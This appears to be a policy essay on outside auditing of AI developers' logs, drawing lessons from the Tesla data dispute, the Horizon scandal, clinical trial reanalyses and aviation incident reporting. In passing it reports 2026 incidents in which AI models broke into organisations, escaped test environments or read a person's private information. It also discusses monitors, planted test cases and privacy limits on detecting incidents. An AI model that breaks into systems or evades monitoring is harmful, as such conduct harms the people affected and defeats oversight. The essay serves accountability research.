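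The judge found that Tesla was honest but wrong when it said the data was absent. Tesla had searched, but its index didn't lead to the data, much as Anthropic's first search in July 2026 missed a whole set of transcripts. Tesla's sincerity was no evidence that its search would have found the snapshot. The plaintiffs could prove the data existed only because the police had kept a second copy outside Tesla's control, which was partly luck. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

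The recovered video did not settle who was to blame. It shows the car detecting the parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour. Smith argued that an attentive driver had plenty of time to react. The plaintiffs argued that the car detected people in its path, kept going and never warned McGee that the road was ending.

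In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is hard to know how much of the verdict reflects the video and how much reflects the jury's anger at Tesla's handling of the data. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the data dispute was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, and that the plaintiffs had inflamed the jury with talk of a cover-up that the judge had not found. It quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the punitive damages were for covering up data. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in July.

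### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office scandal in Britain did far more damage than the other three disputes, partly because the courts began by assuming that the company's records were right. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed missing money, the Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran the branches repay it, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Its cases relied on the claim that no fault in Horizon could explain the shortfall. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions.

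Fujitsu kept two sets of records that could have been used to test the claim. The Known Error Log had thousands of entries on faults and workarounds, and the audit data showed the transactions entered at each branch. Defendants rarely saw either. The Post Office often did not obtain the audit data for its own prosecutions, and its contract limited how many requests it could make without paying extra.

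About 550 sub-postmasters got the error log by suing the Post Office, which at first resisted disclosing it. After reading the log, experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts from outside the branch, which the Post Office had denied for years.

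The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more. Some of the people convicted had gone to prison. By 23 October 2025, officials had identified 611 people whose convictions the law had quashed, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026).

English criminal law had made the error log easier to ignore. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Since then, courts have presumed that computers work correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains. A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption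 with evidence of a fault, but the best evidence was in a log held by Fujitsu, and a sub-postmaster who knew only that the totals were wrong could not easily say which fault to look for.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. Its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, said the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. But according to DIGIT, the ministry also argued that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. It also worried that requiring proof that computers work could slow down trials, according to BCS, the professional body for computing. Few people would want an expert to certify every text message, and the ministry suggested treating such messages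 differently from evidence that software generates.

The presumption made a difference, although the ministry is right that a prosecutor willing to hide an error log might also give false assurances about a computer. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, defence lawyers could have asked what the proof was based on, and the error log would have been an obvious answer. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and cites a bug in the courts' own software that made evidence disappear or appear lost. A member of the House of Lords has proposed an amendment to change the rule. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, replied that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", but the presumption still applied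 at the time.

### Trials that nobody chose for their failures

People remember these disputes because something went badly wrong, so counting them would exaggerate how often company accounts fail. In 2018, Florian Naudet and colleagues published a fairer test in the *BMJ*. They requested the data from all 37 eligible randomised trials that the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had published under policies that required data sharing, so that they could redo the main analyses.

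The researchers got usable data for 17 of the 37 trials, or 46%, a figure that *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* also cites. They fully reproduced the main results of 14 of the 17. They found errors in two others but still reached similar conclusions. The paper on the remaining trial described its methods too poorly for anyone to repeat the analysis. They did not overturn any trial's conclusion.

This is good evidence that published summaries of trials usually hold up when the authors share the data, but the sample is small. Naudet's team found no failures among the 16 trials it could check, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 17%. The other 20 trials may have been just as sound, and their authors may have been too busy to reply or worried about patients' privacy. But authors who doubt their results also have a reason to withhold the data, and a study of shared data can't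 detect this.

The figure is much higher among published reanalyses. In *JAMA* in 2014, Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues examined 37 reanalyses of trials and found that 13 (35%) had led to a different interpretation from the original paper. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent researchers. Some gap between 35% and Naudet's zero is to be expected, because researchers have more reason to reanalyse a trial they suspect, and to publish if they find something new. Some of the reanalyses also used different statistical methods, so a changed interpretation doesn't always mean that the original was wrong. Naudet's result is the better guide for an ordinary trial, though Ebrahim's may be more accurate for one that someone already has reason to doubt.

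A promise to share data is weak evidence that outsiders will see it. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) looked at 487 trials in three leading medical journals. They found that 68.6% of the papers declared that data would be shared, but they found only two sets of patient data on a journal's website. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before a common journal policy on data sharing with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and whether data were shared. Naudet and co-authors, in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, want journals to enforce their policies and check that the data arrive.

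### From patients and cars to AI logs

The medical evidence probably makes summaries of AI logs look safer than they are, partly because Naudet's team worked with data that the trial's staff had already coded. Reanalysing coded data can catch a wrong calculation, but would not have caught the relabelled suicidal events in Study 329. The equivalent for an AI test would be to recompute a score from a spreadsheet of passes and failures. An outsider would still need to read the transcripts to check whether the grader marked the runs correctly.

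The other is the kind of claim. The main result of a drug trial is usually an average over many patients, so a few wrong entries rarely change the conclusion. But one entry can disprove a claim that something never happened. Suppose a drug helps 60% of 300 patients and a placebo helps 45% of another 300. If a reviewer finds that the trial wrongly counted three patients on the drug as helped, the drug still helps 59%. If a developer reports no break-ins in 600 test runs and a reviewer finds three, the developer's claim is false.

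The sharing policies may also have contributed to Naudet's result. The studies appeared in journals that required data sharing, so their authors had a reason to check their work carefully before publishing. Developers who never expect an outsider to open their logs have less reason to do so. If the policies did improve accuracy, a regulator that ended access because of the high success rate would risk losing that accuracy. Nobody can separate this effect from ordinary honesty with so small a sample and no comparison group.

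Developers do have some advantages over the companies in the four disputes. Their transcripts often record an AI agent's actions in great detail, whereas NASA had no data on the moments before a Camry sped up. A developer that keeps its logs can also search them again without waiting for a lawsuit. The four disputes lasted years partly because outsiders had to fight for records that somebody could have searched in weeks. The plaintiffs in Florida got the snapshot five and a half years after the crash, and Study 329's forms reached independent readers more than a decade after the paper was published.

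The disputes also show that outsiders need access to the right layer of records. For Study 329, that was the doctors' notes rather than the coded table, and for Horizon it was the error log rather than the branch accounts. Tesla's critics needed a copy of the data from outside the company. An AI evaluator who receives a clean folder of transcripts might similarly need the raw outputs from before grading or the list of known faults in the test software. Even the right layer may not be enough. In the Toyota dispute, experts who had read the same code still disagreed about what had happened on the road.

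None of this evidence gives a rate for AI. Nobody has taken a random sample of developers' claims that something did not happen and checked each against the complete logs, as Naudet's team tried to do for trials. A regulator could do this fairly cheaply by drawing 20 such claims a year at random from system cards and incident reports and having evaluators check them. If 5% of the claims were false and the evaluators detected every false one, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first year. If they found none, the upper limit on the share of false claims would be about 14%, which would still allow for serious failures. The limit would fall with each further year in which they found no false claims. If a developer refused to open its logs, the regulator would have to count the claim as missing data rather than as confirmed.

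## Whether outside access harms privacy and honest reporting

To check 20 random claims a year, evaluators would have to read the transcripts behind them, and some of those would contain conversations between a model and people who never agreed to an audit. The checks could also leave everyone knowing less, because a company that expects outsiders to read its records may keep fewer of them or search them less carefully. American aviation has dealt with this second problem for 50 years.

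### Accident investigators and cockpit recordings

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and punishes people who break them, and NASA collects confidential reports of smaller events.

After a crash, the NTSB takes the flight recorders and can subpoena other records, so it doesn't need the airline's consent. The cockpit voice recording is the most sensitive of these records, because it may hold private remarks or a pilot's last words. The NTSB is forbidden by federal law to publish the audio, and it releases only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge can let the parties hear the recording if they could not otherwise get a fair trial, but must keep it confidential. The FAA's rules also bar it from using the recording to fine pilots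 or suspend their licences.

Aviation investigators therefore hear everything and decide what the public needs to read. In METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer made most of those decisions. A law on AI incidents could copy the aviation rule by letting investigators read complete transcripts and publish whatever is relevant to the cause.

Forcing someone to hand over a record does little good if the record no longer exists. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident.

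An airline can hardly hide a crash, so the NTSB's powers probably don't discourage much reporting. A near miss is easier to hide because the pilots may be the only people who know about it. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 were more like near misses in this respect, since even the organisations that the models broke into often didn't notice them.

### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

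The FAA wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but it could also take away their licences. It recognised that this power "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. So it asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976.

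Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA. Analysts may phone the reporter with questions before they remove the identifying details and destroy the original. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident (FAA, 2021). NASA forwards those reports to the relevant agencies with the names attached.

The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists four conditions under which the FAA waives the fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must also have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they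 "became aware or should have been aware" of it.

Under the aviation wording, "should have been aware", a pilot who ignored the obvious would lose the waiver. The same words would be useful in AI law, where deadlines now start only once a developer knows of an incident.

### Whether protection brings in more reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA now gives the usual figure as more than 10,000 a month and the total as over 2.3 million. Clearly many people trust the system enough to use it, but air traffic has also grown, electronic forms have made reporting easier, and airlines' own reporting programmes now pass reports to NASA. The count also falls when there are fewer flights. It dropped by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and that drop isn't evidence that pilots had become less honest.

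Denmark offers a better comparison because its rules changed at a single point in time. In 2001 it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and exempted the controllers who filed them from punishment. Naviair, the state company that employs the controllers, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Traffic growth could not explain a 65-fold increase in a year, but the protection may not explain all of it either, because the law also punished failure to report. The Danish case suggests that a duty to report and protection for the reporter can work together.

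A rapid change in the number of reports can be hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a similar scheme for charter airlines and other small operators. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation that runs the scheme suggests better weather, better training and safer flying as reasons, but admits that people may have been reporting less.

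The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would be a poor model for checking a developer's claim that nothing went wrong, because reporting is voluntary and NASA destroys the original reports, which an auditor would want to reread. ASRS also gives its immunity to individuals, and an AI developer is a company that could use the same immunity to avoid paying for damage it caused. A similar system for AI might protect an engineer who reports a dismissed alert, while still letting investigators demand the logs from the employer.

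### METR's concern about future invitations

The most direct evidence that access and candour can conflict in AI comes from METR, which admitted that concern about future invitations influenced its August 2026 report on OpenAI. METR explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the concern affected its decisions about wording and redactions.

The footnote is evidence about METR's candour rather than OpenAI's. METR doesn't say which passages it would have written differently, though the concern presumably softened its wording. The footnote doesn't show that OpenAI searched its logs less carefully because outsiders were coming. In fact, OpenAI gave METR far more transcripts after a draft included a warning about how much was missing.

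The NTSB doesn't depend on companies to invite it back, and a public authority with similar powers over AI developers wouldn't either. But such an authority would give a reluctant company a reason to create fewer records, since the company could no longer refuse to show them. Mandatory access would therefore work best alongside record-keeping rules like those for brokers.

An evaluator's confidentiality promises also limit what it can tell the public. METR tells staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Outside official statements, staff should also avoid blanket remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to being able to do some task. An easy mistake, according to METR's policy, is to confirm that METR doesn't have access to something, because someone could then work out by elimination what it does have access to. These precautions are sensible, but they mean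 outsiders can't infer much from METR's silence about a company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also need employees who will tell them which records exist. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third was Jasmine Wang.

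OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

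Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. They say that Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

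On 22 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. They deny breaking any rules, and in their letter they say they were not the source of the article. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI said this was not the sole reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

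Greenblatt was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, so the reported chats are connected to the outside review. But he also does other research, and the suspected leak concerned model designs rather than logs of the attack. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping such leaks. It has not published its findings, and disappearing messages leave little to check, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

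Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify narrower access for auditors, and say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They are well placed to know the company's culture but also have a grievance against it. Access had not ended by late October, when OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and METR had published its review of OpenAI's monitoring. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whoever is right. The three write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. A written list of approved channels, with both sides keeping the messages, would protect the employee as well as the company.

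### How to tell whether access reduces reporting

None of this shows that developers who open their logs search less hard for incidents, and counting reports wouldn't be enough to test that. If a developer reported 20 incidents in the year before evaluators gained access and 12 in the year after, the drop might mean that its models behaved better, that its staff searched less, or that they found incidents and didn't report them.

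Planted cases can help separate these explanations for a fall from 20 reported incidents to 12. If the developer's reviewers catch 80% of planted cases in both years, there were probably about 25 incidents in the first year and 15 in the second, which looks like a real improvement. If the share they catch falls from 80% to 48%, both years are consistent with 25 incidents, and the developer has become worse at finding them. Even with planted cases, a fall from 20 to 12 could easily be chance, so a regulator would need data from several years or several companies.

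Planted cases can't show whether a developer hides incidents it finds. To check this, a regulator could collect break-ins that victims or cloud hosts discovered independently and see what share the developer had also reported. Another warning sign would be a change in record-keeping, such as shorter retention periods, more tests without logging, or staff moving discussions to disappearing messages.

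The claim that outside access makes companies look less hard for incidents is plausible but has not been tested. The best test would be to open the logs at some developers a year before others and compare the two groups. The result would be rough because there are only a handful of leading developers, but no one has published even a rough comparison. There is slight evidence against the claim from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic found its January incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

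### Personal details in released chats

Researchers have much better evidence on privacy. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues studied conversations from WildChat, the public dataset of volunteers' chats. They found personal details in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People paste in whole letters or files that contain names. Many chats also described sexual preferences or drug use without including a name or address, so a filter that searches for names and addresses would have missed them.

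Removing the names doesn't make a text anonymous either. In a test by Rui Xin and colleagues, a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical case descriptions. The patients were fictional, so the test measured how much information remained, not how many people someone could identify. In January 2026, Tianshi Li used an ordinary language model with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. Anthropic's AI interviewer had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had published them without the participants' names. Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work, but later models will probably be better at tracing other people.

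Logs can identify people even when their names have been removed. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and her relatives. This was possible because AOL had kept each person's searches together. An auditor looking for persistent misuse also needs each person's records kept together, since one odd question about explosives may mean little unless the same account has asked 30.

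*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report on researchers' access to chat logs, gives another reason why an auditor might want more than a chat's anonymous text. A request to write an email about an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone owed money by an acquaintance, and the text would be the same. The account's history might distinguish them, but that history also identifies the user.

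### What outsiders can test under each protection

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways, each of which also limits the claims an outsider can test.

| Protection | Claims an outsider can still test | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading: vetted people read the original records on the developer's premises | No incident occurred in these runs; a safeguard worked in this conversation | Patterns that take more time to find; anything someone wants to recheck later |
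| De-identification: outsiders get copies without personal details | A certain output is rare; a filter blocks most requests of some kind | Repeated misuse by one person; who a target was |
| Automated summaries: a model describes groups of similar chats | A use is uncommon; a use has not grown | Anything that only a few people did |
| Secure computing environment: outsiders run their own searches but can't take the data away | A harm is below some rate; the developer's monitor finds most cases | Single cases, if the system adds noise or hides small groups |

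On-site reading keeps the most detail, so it suits claims about particular incidents, but it protects users only if the readers are few and trustworthy. De-identification suits questions about outputs, such as how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, which is why a court could use it for the 20 million chats in the newspapers' case.

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an automated summary system. A Claude model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without personal details. Clio discards groups with too few users. On artificial chats with a known mix of topics, it recovered the mix with 94% accuracy, so its summaries are good evidence about common uses. But if the minimum were 50 accounts and 30 people asked for help with a weapon, their group would not appear. An outsider with only the summaries could test a claim that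 such requests were uncommon, but not a claim that there were none.

A secure computing environment lets an outsider run searches where the data is held. OpenAI used one in 2025, for a study of how people use ChatGPT, to compare users' chats with their occupations. Its researchers could take out only totals covering at least 100 users. An outside auditor could use such a system to run a monitor that the developer had not designed, plant test cases and measure how many the monitor detected. The auditor would still need an independent count of the chats, because the developer decides which chats to load.

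Nicholas suggests combining such environments with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular record is in the data. Adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This makes it hard to show that there were no incidents, because "no incidents" and "one incident" differ by exactly one record. With ε = 1, a result can change the odds between them by a factor of at most about 2.7, so even a perfect search could lower a 10% suspicion that there was one incident only to about 4%. With ten incidents in ten separate records, the limit rises to about 22,000, so the same system can test whether a harm is common.

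Auditors could get around this by running a monitor over all the chats inside the secure environment, then having a few vetted people read the flagged ones on site, without added noise. The harm to privacy would depend on how often the monitor raised false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless chat in 1,000 would expose about 10,000 people's conversations out of ten million. At one in 100,000, it would expose about 100. A judge or privacy regulator could set a limit on how many people's conversations could be exposed before the search began.

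### Internal tests and agents

Logs of a developer's own tests raise fewer privacy problems, because most contain no customer conversations. But the model in Anthropic's January incident read one person's private information, and agents that help staff may see employees' emails. Investigators can remove or seal such passages without losing the record of what the model did.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. A chain of thought that explains why a model acted may also show competitors how the model works or give them text to train their own models on. OpenAI withheld even small details from METR's published report, including figures on transcript length and part of the name one agent had given itself, and METR gives intellectual property as the reason for both. De-identification can't solve this, because the secret may be in the reasoning itself. Summarizing the reasoning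 may leave out the sentence that reveals a motive.

On-site reading deals with secrecy better, since METR could read the unredacted transcripts even though OpenAI limited what was published. It works only if the readers don't leak. METR limits who knows about an unreleased model, and it logs and reviews its own slips and near misses.

These logs mostly don't need privacy protections that blur single cases, such as adding noise to a count of sandbox escapes or hiding a group that contains only one run. An outsider could therefore test the claim "no model broke out of its test environment" much more exactly than the claim "no customer misused the model". The number of runs may be commercially sensitive because it hints at a developer's computing power, but an evaluator could instead publish the share of runs it searched and the share of planted cases it found.
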